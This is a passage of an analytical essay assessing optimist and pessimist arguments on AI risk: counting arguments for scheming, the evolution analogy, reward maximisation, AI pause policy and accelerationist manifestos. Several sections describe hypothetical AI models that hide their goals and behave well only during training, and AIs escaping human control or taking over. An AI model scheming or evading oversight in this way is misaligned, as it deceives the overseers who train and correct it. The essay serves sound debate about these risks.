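The passages that the critics quote include no calculation for the number, and Belrose's reply to Byrnes doesn't give one either. The number seems to reflect how confident Pope and Belrose felt after making the arguments above. They call the danger "a tail risk worth considering", which is a reasonable way to present a personal estimate, but readers can't see how they arrived at it.

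The critics don't all use the 1% figure for the same risk either. Byrnes introduces it as the risk of extinction, then disputes it as the probability that AI will ever take over, which is a broader event if people could survive a takeover. Marks's figure of less than 1% covers only the risk from failed bootstrapping. This is consistent with the essay, since the risk from one source can't exceed the total. But the essay's estimate is a stronger claim, because its 1% also has to cover every other route to disaster, including Byrnes's case in which an easy technical solution exists and people don't use it.

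A simple calculation illustrates the confidence involved. Suppose that people have to pass control safely through ten successive generations of AI, that each transfer has the same independent chance of failing, and that any failure is fatal. To keep the total risk at 1%, each transfer can have at most a 1 − 0.99^(1/10) chance of failing, or about 0.1%. These assumptions are invented, and they're harsh, since people might notice a failure and repair it. A good chance of repair would make the requirement much easier to meet. Pope and Belrose could have argued for that chance, or for a different model, which would have given readers an argument to dispute.

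Their critics' own numbers are little better supported. Greenblatt suggests a risk of around 15% even from AIs with exactly human abilities, if companies run them in huge numbers and at high speed, but he doesn't derive that figure either. Byrnes says that nobody can think carefully and fairly about the subject and arrive at 1%, although he also stresses how uncertain it is. Marks asks only for an argument for the step that the low figure depends on most, which doesn't require a rival number.

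## How good are the optimists' attacks on the arguments for doom?

Pope and Belrose have also written essays with a narrower aim than "AI is easy to control". These essays try to show that particular pessimist arguments fail. This is easier than predicting how superhuman AI will behave, and Pope and Belrose do it better. But an argument can fail while its conclusion is true, so refuting an argument for doom removes a reason to expect doom without showing that AI will be safe.

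### Evolution as a precedent

Pessimists draw two lessons from human evolution. The first is that training might reward an AI for one thing and produce an AI that wants another. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and mostly want other things. The second is that abilities can grow quickly. Humans came to reshape the world in a way that chimpanzees don't, and *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a similar "sharp left turn" for AI.

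Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, mainly attacks the second lesson. On his account, what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes reach the next generation. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it gathers information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. He argues that humans took off because culture began to save some of the enormous amount of learning that each generation had been losing.

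AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on that scale. Pope says that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the training process, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, because other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

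One critic replied to Pope because the prize had drawn attention to what he considered a misleading account of evolutionary history. Pope's account leaves too little room for animal culture, since young songbirds learn their songs from adults. If other species have long had some culture without advancing rapidly, culture alone can't explain why humans did. This objection doesn't affect Pope's point about AI training, which depends on how developers use computing power.

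He goes further and says that once we understand the mechanism and know it doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap". He points out that the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent, and that sceptics don't apply it elsewhere. A reply to Mowshowitz defends the landmine example as a case where two situations look alike but have entirely different causes. That is a good reason to reject evolution as a basis for estimating how fast AI will improve. But evolution still shows that a selection process can produce minds with aims of their own, because one example is enough to show that something is possible.

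Pope deals with the first lesson more briefly, summarising part of a longer post that objected to a 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. He rejects the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that misbehaved once released into the modern one. Brains learn afresh in every lifetime, he argues, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern office worker are the products of two different training runs, and contraception is not an example of a finished system going wrong when its inputs change. This is a good answer to anyone who uses contraception to predict what a finished AI will do after release, but a weaker one to the simpler observation that selection for descendants never produced people who mainly wanted descendants, in either environment. Pope again explains this by the two-level process, which AI training lacks.

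The essay's title covers only the evidence from evolution, and the text is more cautious than its tone suggests. In a section headed "Fast takeoff is still possible", Pope describes two ways AI could suddenly improve. AIs could speed up AI research, or they could gather new training data for themselves. He considers the second riskier because it allows feedback loops that might lead an AI away from human values. He expects existing alignment methods to keep working in both cases, mostly because methods such as learning from human ratings have carried over from one model design to the next. He also calls it very important to measure how much each new advance interferes with them. These are forecasts, and his refutation of the evolution analogy doesn't support them.

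Pope had refuted the evolution analogy as an argument for a sharp left turn. Byrnes agreed in 2025 that evolution is not a great analogy, but he still expects the turn for a different reason. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the brains they had 100,000 years ago, because they kept learning without a teacher. Byrnes expects the turn when AIs can do the same.

The prize doesn't settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy's contest invited challenges to the views behind its own grants and drew 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023). According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries. A reader of *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* asked whether the funder was now less worried, and was told that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The argument has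 nevertheless stayed in use, and the start-up Mechanize made a version of it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

### The counting argument and its parody

The second target is an argument for expecting AI models to scheme, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report. The argument is that an honest model needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants later, its best strategy is to behave well during training. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

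Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to answer new questions correctly. A network that overfits, meaning that it memorises its training data and learns nothing general, can give any answers to new questions. More possible networks therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits. But networks usually generalise, so something must be wrong with this kind of reasoning.

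A small example makes the problem clear. Take ten points on the line y = 2x, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, and hold back an eleventh at x = 6, where the right answer is 12. Now consider the functions

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 8)(x − 9)(x − 10)(x − 11).

Each of them passes through all ten points, whatever c is, because the long product is zero at every one. At x = 6 the product is 120 × (−120) = −14,400, so the function gives 12 − 14,400c. If c can be any whole number from −50 to 50, 101 functions fit the data, and 100 of them miss the eleventh point by at least 14,400. Someone who gave each function an equal chance would bet 100 to 1 against the right answer. A small neural network trained on the ten points will normally give an answer close to 12.

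Belrose and Pope use a larger example from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible totals, so about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 sums right. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the remaining sums right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet networks trained on the 992 sums do generalise to new ones.

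Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. The experiment rewarded networks during training for doing badly on a separate set of data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalise well, so ordinary training misses bad solutions even when they are near good ones.

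Belrose and Pope say the mistake is using the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until somebody specifies the process, and for AI the process is training.

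### Counting what training can reach

Hubinger objected in the comments that Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument he doesn't make. He thinks one should count the ways of building each function, such as the settings of a network's weights that produce it, and that a simple function has far more of these than a complicated one.

Another commenter imagined the network as a one-megabyte file, which holds about 8 million bits. Suppose a table of the training data takes up half of it. That leaves 4 million bits free, so at most 2^4,000,000 files contain the table, including every possible way of answering new questions. Now suppose a general rule takes only 8,000 bits. The other 7,992,000 bits can contain anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so about 2^7,992,000 files follow the rule. A file picked at random from all of these will almost certainly follow the rule. This way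 of counting correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the parody doesn't work against it.

Hubinger's reply defends a version of the counting argument but concedes a lot. He accepts that counting functions is not a valid way to make the argument, which was the main point of the parody. He also accepts that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do the corrected count, and says he has no airtight proof that deception is likely. That leaves a hypothesis about what training favours, which only evidence about training can settle. Belrose and Pope did not invent the cruder argument, however. A critic quoted a talk in which Hubinger counted the models in each class and found "essentially only one" that shared its makers' goals exactly. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level.

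An overfitted network also differs from a schemer in how it handles new questions. The overfitted network fails at the eleventh point, where it answers −14,388 (for c = 1) instead of 12, while a competent schemer gets the eleventh point right, and the hundredth, because right answers serve its purpose. The finding that networks do well on new questions is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. Carlsmith similarly argues in his reply to the essay that if training tends to produce some type of model, and this explains why networks don't overfit, Belrose and Pope still have to show that schemers are not of that type. The obvious candidate is simple models, and a schemer's goal can be very simple.

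The argument continued after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A LessWrong reviewer disliked much of the essay but gave it "a very grudging +9" for the comparison with overfitting, then cut the score to +1 after a comment by Byrnes. Byrnes had argued that every goal is compatible with success in training, since a schemer with any goal would give the right answers. But he conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against it, and that counting is negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out this sort of scheming.

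The reviewer cited an experiment on the other side, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right instead. Putting the coin somewhere random in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. If training tended to produce wrong goals simply because there are more of them, such a small change shouldn't have worked. This is real evidence for the optimists, but the AI was far too simple to know that it was in training, let alone to fake good behaviour to get through it.

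### From a failed argument to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming is very unlikely to emerge spontaneously in future AI, putting the chance at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody alone can't support this number. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance of scheming, or odds of 1 to 9, before the counting argument multiplied their odds by four, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the argument fails, they should go back to 10%. To reach 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, they would need new evidence strong enough to divide their original odds by 111.

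The essay offers some evidence of this kind, but "very briefly", and promises more detail later. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle to carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Both are reasonable, testable ideas about training. Carlsmith found this line of inquiry much more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and wanted to see it worked out.

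A longer part of the essay argues that goals are only a way of describing behaviour. On this view, an AI has no separate "goal slot" that training might fill with the wrong thing, and a developer who has trained the right behaviour has nothing more to worry about. One example is a hospital system that generates many plans for operations and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope think that if it searched harder, it would find silly plans that fool its own scoring, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, but would not blackmail the administrator. The example does show that an internal score needn't turn into a cunning long-term ambition. Carlsmith replied that people book flights to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI that planned as people do would have goals in a strong enough sense to scheme.

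Belrose and Pope also write that evolution only had to produce creatures that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. One commenter wondered how this fits with South Korea's fertility rate of 0.78 children per woman.

Carlsmith's preferred argument is vaguer than the one in the parody. There seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason training would avoid them. He calls this "not especially principled", and Belrose and Pope agree. He defended it with a story about Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If you know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese is a sensible guess. Learning that he once went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses shouldn't change that guess much. But the story works only for someone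 with so little evidence, because good evidence about Bob's tastes, or about training, would soon matter more than the number of options.

Even a sympathetic commenter found the title's "no evidence" too strong. This commenter thought the counting argument weak and doubted that scheming would lead to extinction, but still rejected the 0.1%. The reply in the essay's defence was that "no evidence" is a fair way to describe a negligible amount. That would be fine in conversation, but it is careless in the title of an essay about exact probabilistic reasoning. *Counting arguments in AI safety* is more moderate. Its writer thinks that such arguments should count as some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how developers train AI, and distrusts anyone who claims to predict the motives of future AI with certainty, "whether to justify optimism or pessimism".

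### Does the whole case for doom depend on counting?

Belrose and Pope say they surveyed the main arguments for scheming. Carlsmith denies this, because his report contains two other arguments that depend on the path training takes, and not only on how many models of each kind exist. In one, an AI first picks up a goal that happens to correlate with good performance, then becomes clever enough to see that it benefits from hiding that goal. In the other, training turns an AI with a wrong goal into a schemer because this is the shortest way to a high score. He thinks the variety of possible goals plays some part in both arguments, but each needs its own answer. The sympathetic commenter raised a simpler possibility, that developers might accidentally reward deceit.

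Gyges takes the opposite view in *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gyges thinks that counting has always been the core of the position of MIRI, the institute where both men work. The essay compares MIRI's argument to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Evolution reaches working proteins in small steps from other working proteins, and developers likewise build each AI from human data and earlier AIs. Gyges supports the charge with quotations, including MIRI's statement that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it.

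The quotations show that MIRI's writers often argue from the size of the space of possible minds, but not that this is their only reason. Gyges discusses another, the claim that almost any capable agent will seek power. The comparison with creationism also helps the optimists less than it seems to. Natural selection finds proteins that work by removing those that don't. Training removes AIs that behave badly where the developers can see it, so a schemer, which behaves well there, can survive it. Gyges grants that AI is not inherently safe and that incautious developers could still cause a catastrophe, a position far from both "everyone dies" and 0.1%.

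Pope has other worries, none of which requires an AI with secret goals. He told Oregon State University that he is concerned about a few organisations controlling AI, more effective censorship, and social progress stopping.

### Alex Turner disowns his own arguments

In March 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published an essay arguing that many arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong. He had written it as a memo for a retreat, after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. Turner had once argued for the other side. He wrote two technical papers on why AI systems would tend to seek power, and now calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He says he lost thousands of hours to a mistaken idea about reward.

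The mistake, as he sees it, appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a founding text of the field. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. Such a system would eventually seize control of the signal itself, so the method looked unpromising. Turner answers with the mathematics of training. In the simplest version, after the AI takes an action, the algorithm changes the weights by

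Δw = η · R · ∇log p,

where p is the probability that the network gave to that action, R is the reward, and η is again the step size. A larger reward makes a larger change in favour of the same action. R is therefore a setting that controls how strongly each experience alters the network, and nothing in the formula requires the network to want it. (Widely used algorithms replace R with how much better the result was than expected, as Turner notes.) He adds that the supposedly unpromising method later helped to make GPT-4 useful and well behaved.

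Turner is right that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. But the formula doesn't exclude it, because it describes how the weights change and doesn't specify what a trained network will pursue. Turner himself mentions the best counterexample. Human brains use a kind of reinforcement learning, and people often come to care about something close to their own reward.

On scheming he repeats the parody, but improves on the published essay by saying directly that people who make the counting argument counted the wrong things. He thinks a sound argument would need an estimate of how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which nobody can make yet. He is also unusually clear about the limits of his case. He offers no positive argument that alignment is easy, and says his section on counting doesn't prove scheming impossible. He considers only models that learn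 to predict text and then receive light training from human ratings, and leaves out AIs that people deliberately train to act on their own. He and Hubinger, his main opponent in these threads, disagree less than their tone suggests, since Hubinger also thinks scheming is unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text, and worries more about the training that comes afterwards.

Turner's tone is much less careful than his disclaimers. He considers the case "closed" until somebody produces better counting arguments, and calls the basis of some policy proposals "total bogus". He says that without the counting argument the probability of scheming "plummets", which is true for people who believed in scheming mainly because of it. Although he supports testing for scheming, and strict measures if anybody observes an AI spontaneously seeking power, he doesn't think governments should legislate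 as if scheming were probable. His refutation supports that position only if we assume that no other argument makes scheming likely, and that lawmakers should wait for a danger to become probable before they act. Turner argues for part of the first assumption. Governments don't usually accept the second, since they regulate nuclear reactors without expecting any particular one to melt down.

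## How do technical optimists get from easy alignment to opposing a pause?

Turner moves from a refuted argument to a view on legislation in only a few sentences. Belrose and Pope had made policy arguments at much greater length six months earlier, during an Effective Altruism Forum debate on whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause here means a halt, by law or agreement, to training more capable AI systems. An open letter had called for one in the spring of 2023. *Debate series*, the forum's announcement, lists three opening posts for 16 September: an overview of how a pause would work by David Manheim, a policy proposal by Thomas Larsen, and a post by Belrose on the risks of pausing.

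Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. The essay also introduced the white-box argument, which she believed nobody had yet put in writing. The comparison with children, the claim that gradient descent will detect a murder plot and the sentence about the "innate reward system" all appeared there before they appeared in "AI is easy to control". The technical case for easy control therefore began as part of a policy argument. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, soon repeated the policy argument without the technical one. Its post *Does an AI Pause make sense?* (2023) quotes her three main reasons against a pause and stops just before the sentence that announces the white-box argument.

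### Reasons that hold even if alignment is hard

Belrose expects a pause to damage safety research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She thinks good research needs a feedback loop, in which people see how a model behaves, correct it and look again. As evidence, she cites the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Researchers then had no general AI to study, so they mostly wrote theory, which she thinks did little good and some harm.

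The argument that alignment researchers need strong models to experiment on doesn't require optimism, since someone who thinks alignment is very hard needs them at least as much. It does assume that researchers have little left to learn from GPT-4. Belrose's optimism supports that assumption, because she finds it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned than it was. Byrnes asked under the essay whether she really believed that no useful work remained without stronger models, and another commenter thought there was enough to study in GPT-4 alone for hundreds of doctoral theses. Belrose answered a similar objection by saying that she expected research to be considerably worse during a pause, not to return literally to pure theory.

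Part of her account of the theoretical years is weakly supported too. She cited the researcher Rohin Shah's review to show that one older research programme is mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah replied that he doesn't think so and that his review doesn't support the claim. Turner, whom she also cited, did agree with her, with "moderate confidence".

Progress might also jump when a pause ended. Most proposals would stop the training of new models but not the development of better chips, and Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would be 2^4 = 16 times faster after ten years and 2^8 = 256 times faster after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all the added computing power. This is known as a hardware overhang, and it would leave people little time to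 notice and correct a misbehaving AI. Belrose points out that Yudkowsky and Soares also see the danger in having only one chance to get things right, and a pessimist can fully accept this reason for opposing a pause.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the comments that the size of the jump depends on where governments set the limit. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. If powerful AI would normally arrive with a training run of 10^30, a limit of 10^28 might hold until better algorithms produced powerful AI below it, so the pause would never have to end in a jump. He admitted that nobody knows the right number, and he mostly agreed with Belrose about pauses with a low limit.

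Belrose's other main reason for opposing a pause is that one in only a few countries would push the work elsewhere. Illegal labs would rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would work remotely for foreign companies, and other governments would try to get ahead while they could. Moving the work to careless labs would do much less harm if alignment were easy enough for them to manage, so this reason matters more if alignment is hard.

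### Reasons that need alignment to be easy

Belrose opens by arguing that people who want a pause bear the burden of proof, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, a LessWrong copy of the essay, replied that most technologies have practically no risk of causing a catastrophe. Belrose's argument about the burden of proof holds only if the same is true of AI.

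Her case against a global pause depends even more on optimism. She thinks such a pause is very unlikely, but that if it worked, the global government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. In the comments she put the chance of this at roughly 30–40%, and the existential risk from failed alignment at 1–2%. With those numbers, a global pause would add far more risk than it removed, even if it removed all of the alignment risk. Someone who put the alignment risk at 60% could accept her figure for tyranny, consider the two outcomes equally bad, and still want a pause that removed nearly all of the alignment risk.

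Manheim objected that "the efforts working" could mean very different things, from a world body with military powers that stops chip production to an ordinary treaty with inspectors. He pointed out that treaties have contained nuclear weapons fairly well without creating a world dictatorship. Belrose allowed some chance that a treaty would be enough, but thought enforcement would very probably need global government. This part of her case depends mostly on the 30–40% figure, and she gave no calculation for it.

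### The missing premises

Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he couldn't see what optimism about alignment had to do with the pause debate. She replied that if alignment is easy, a pause has less to gain, so its unintended effects should count for more. He answered that optimism also implies smaller unintended effects, since an easily aligned AI is less dangerous after a sudden jump. He suggested that the argument could work if the optimism depended on smooth progress.

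Belrose writes in her essay that almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps, so her view is that alignment is easy as long as progress is gradual. A pause threatens that condition, which makes her position coherent. But "AI is easy to control if it improves gradually" is a more limited claim than the title of the later essay.

To get from "a technical solution is easy" to "do not pause", a reader also has to accept three premises:

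1. Developers will use the solution. A method that works is no help in a lab that leaves it out to save money or win a race.
2. The solution also covers misuse and competition, or something else does. An AI that faithfully serves its owner will serve a dictator too.
3. Delay costs more than the risk it would remove. A small remaining risk can still justify a delay that is cheap and effective.

Belrose argues at length for the third, listing loopholes, hostile relations between countries and political fights over when to end the pause. She concedes that at least some of this picture is probably wrong. The white-box argument is about what developers can do to an AI, so it doesn't establish any of the three.

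Pope's contribution to the debate, "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse", gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Belrose recommends the essay to her readers. Pope argues that people can control AIs far more easily than they can control one another, partly for the technical reasons he and Belrose later gave in "AI is easy to control", and partly because an AI has no rights and can't sue. He adds that training the best models is very expensive, which favours large organisations, although running a trained model is cheap, which may spread its skills widely.

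Pope thinks this ease of control is itself dangerous, because governments, companies and rich people will be able to turn money directly into extremely loyal intelligence. An authoritarian state could have AIs read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison, and he thinks this probably doesn't require a model as capable as GPT-4. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this sort of danger as a problem in its own right, and lists the possibility that efforts could backfire among the arguments against working on it.

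Pope thinks a pause that affected all the leading labs equally would very probably reduce centralisation, because others could catch up, while a pause on only half of them would probably increase it. He doesn't conclude that every pause is bad, and a reader who accepts everything he says about easy control and worries mainly about concentrated power has a reason to support some pauses. He would also limit regulators to narrow, measurable safety concerns and forbid governments to use AI for mass censorship.

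### An easy solution that nobody has to use

Byrnes disputes the first premise. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the control problem has an easy technical solution, but he still thinks a catastrophic AI takeover is likely. He worries about an AI that badly wants something to happen in the world, as a person might badly want to get out of debt. If that desire is stronger than the AI's habits of obedience, and the AI is capable enough, escaping human control will help it get what it wants.

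Byrnes gives several reasons why people might build such an AI even if an easy solution let developers avoid it. People desperate to win a war or make a fortune may decide that the best way is an AI that wants the same thing just as much. Others will feel it is wrong to create only servants with no aspirations of their own. Some will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, a few think AI should replace humanity as the next step of evolution, and some just want to see what happens. For the last group, he cites ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity.

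The list makes it very plausible that somebody will try. It is weaker evidence that they will succeed, because there would also be many obedient AIs that could help stop a disobedient one. Byrnes accepts that the outcome depends on regulation and on whether attack or defence is easier, among other things. He leans towards pessimism but says reasonable people can disagree. His argument that a technical solution doesn't guarantee a safe outcome doesn't require him to be sure of disaster.

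### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on the first premise. Let p be the chance that an easy solution exists and works, and q the chance that, if it does, every developer of powerful AI applies it. Suppose that whenever there is no such solution, or somebody leaves it out, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The total risk is then

0.5 × (1 − pq).

The first two rows below use the same technical belief, p = 95%. The other three modify the second row in ways that a pause might.

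| Case | p | q | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain that every developer applies the solution | 95% | 99% | 3.0% |
| Some developers may well leave it out | 95% | 60% | 21.5% |
| Governments use a pause to make it compulsory | 95% | 90% | 7.3% |
| A pause moves work to careless labs | 95% | 50% | 26.3% |
| A pause ends in a jump that the solution may not survive | 70% | 60% | 29.0% |

The value of q can be 60% even if no developer is reckless. If each of 25 developers independently has a 98% chance of applying the solution, the chance that all of them do is 0.98^25, or about 60%.

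When q is 60%, complete certainty that an easy solution exists would reduce the risk only from 21.5% to 20%. When q is 99%, a pause could achieve very little, since even perfect adoption would reduce the risk only from 3.0% to 2.5%. Two people can therefore agree that alignment is 95% likely to be easy but disagree about a pause, because one is much more confident that developers will use the solution.

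They can also disagree about what a pause would do. Someone who expects the outcome in the third row has a strong reason to want a pause, while someone who expects the fourth or fifth has a strong reason to oppose one. The formula leaves out tyranny and the benefits lost through delay, both of which would count against a pause in every row.

People don't divide neatly into optimists who oppose a pause and pessimists who support one. Byrnes, a pessimist, commented under Belrose's essay that he was weakly against the pause.

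### Which pause?

In the example, Belrose's best answer to Byrnes is that a real pause would lower both p and q. She asks readers to judge the pause that governments are likely to adopt, not the one they would design with unlimited power. Byrnes has given a reason to make developers use the solution, but stopping training runs does not by itself make them do so. A badly enforced pause may shift the work to people who are less likely to use it.

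Manheim called this picture "a giant straw man". He quoted passages from the debate, including his own, that also rejected an immediate, temporary pause. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and applying existing laws to AI, and to commit to an international system that would lead to a global moratorium on dangerous models. Another commenter, Jack Malde, added that the United States was in the lead, so even pausing alone would give it time to write standards and regulations.

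Belrose replied that she had read Manheim's plan and still didn't expect enough countries to join. She added that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it. The commenter Gerald Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful and profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive, so giving them up was much easier than giving up a military advantage would be.

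Belrose's case against a pause by a few countries with no plan for what comes next is stronger than the case for one. Her case against a gradual international agreement is much weaker, because it depends on her forecast that the agreement will fail and on an unexplained estimate of how likely tyranny is if it succeeds. Both are judgements about governments, and her knowledge of neural networks gives her no special authority on that subject.

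Her opposition is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. In the comments she supports regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harm connected with a sudden takeoff. She calls slowing AI in general "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium, though she thinks a weaker form of the overhang problem would remain. Three days after publishing the essay, she added a note at the top clarifying that her opposition was "disjunctive", meaning that either of her objections to a global pause would be enough on its own. She does not appear to have changed her view since.

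## What do the accelerationist manifestos offer as argument?

Accelerationists oppose a pause too, but their best-known texts contain almost nothing about how developers train neural networks. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) published a set of notes on physics in 2022. The investor Marc Andreessen published two essays in 2023, one about AI in June and a general manifesto for technology in October. He and the e/acc founders argue mostly from physics, economic history and the motives of people who want to go slower.

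### From thermodynamics to a duty

A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the start-up Extropic.

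Their argument starts from dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). Living things are good at this, so the universe favours life. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so the universe also favours intelligence. Markets move resources to the firms and states that use them best, which makes capitalism another form of intelligence. The conclusion is that people should speed up this process and follow the "will of the universe".

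The physics supports less than this. Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three separate results. The part they need compares a process with the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A burning log produces a great deal of entropy, so ash practically never turns back into a log. But the formula doesn't compare two different futures, such as one with a large civilisation and one with a small one. That comparison also depends on how easily matter can reach each future, which they don't discuss. Nor does the formula give a speed at which anything ought to happen.

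Even if the physics were right, a fact about what the universe tends to do would not give anyone a reason to help it happen. A reader made this point in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe tends to use nitrogen and phosphorus like hers to feed younger living things. If an accelerationist answers that resisting such a powerful tendency is futile, then the tendency doesn't need a movement to support it.

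A better argument in the notes relies on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection rather than on thermodynamics. Under this theorem, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The variance is 0.01², so average growth rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the faster half grows by 9% instead, the variance is 0.04² and average growth rises 16 times as fast. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulators who make everyone do things the same way slow progress, especially because the regulators' models of society are far too simple.

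This is a respectable case for letting people experiment, but it doesn't extend to dangers that everybody shares. Variance improves a population because the worst performers die out or go bankrupt while others carry on, as happens with restaurants and software companies. If a shared danger destroyed our civilisation, there would be no other to carry on.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord also have no particular loyalty to biological life. They think intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. Their forecast could therefore come true in a universe without humans, so people who worry about human extinction have no reason to find it reassuring.

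### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web-browser company, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he had written his June essay because he thought the technology industry had a responsibility to explain itself. He was also alarmed that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, where people were demanding new laws. He therefore wrote partly to influence legislation, which readers should know, though it doesn't make his claims false.

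Andreessen (2023) opens *Why AI Will Save the World* with evidence. He writes that thousands of studies have found that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, including health, income and job performance. He concludes that AI will improve everything that intelligence improves, because it will add machine intelligence to human intelligence. But the studies compare people with one another, and some of the advantages he lists, such as occupational status, are relative, so AI can't raise them for everybody at once. He also applies findings about intelligent people to intelligent software by analogy. The analogy is plausible for a child with a patient AI tutor, but the studies did not test it.

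He also says that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He gives no source, and the number can't be right for income. If someone today lives on $50,000 a year, an ancestor would have had to survive on what $5 a year buys now.

In margin notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen lists the achievements of human intelligence but leaves out weapons. Andreessen expects AI to reduce deaths in war because commanders with better advice will make fewer mistakes. Jacobs answers that many commanders kill people deliberately, and that better advice would help them do it.

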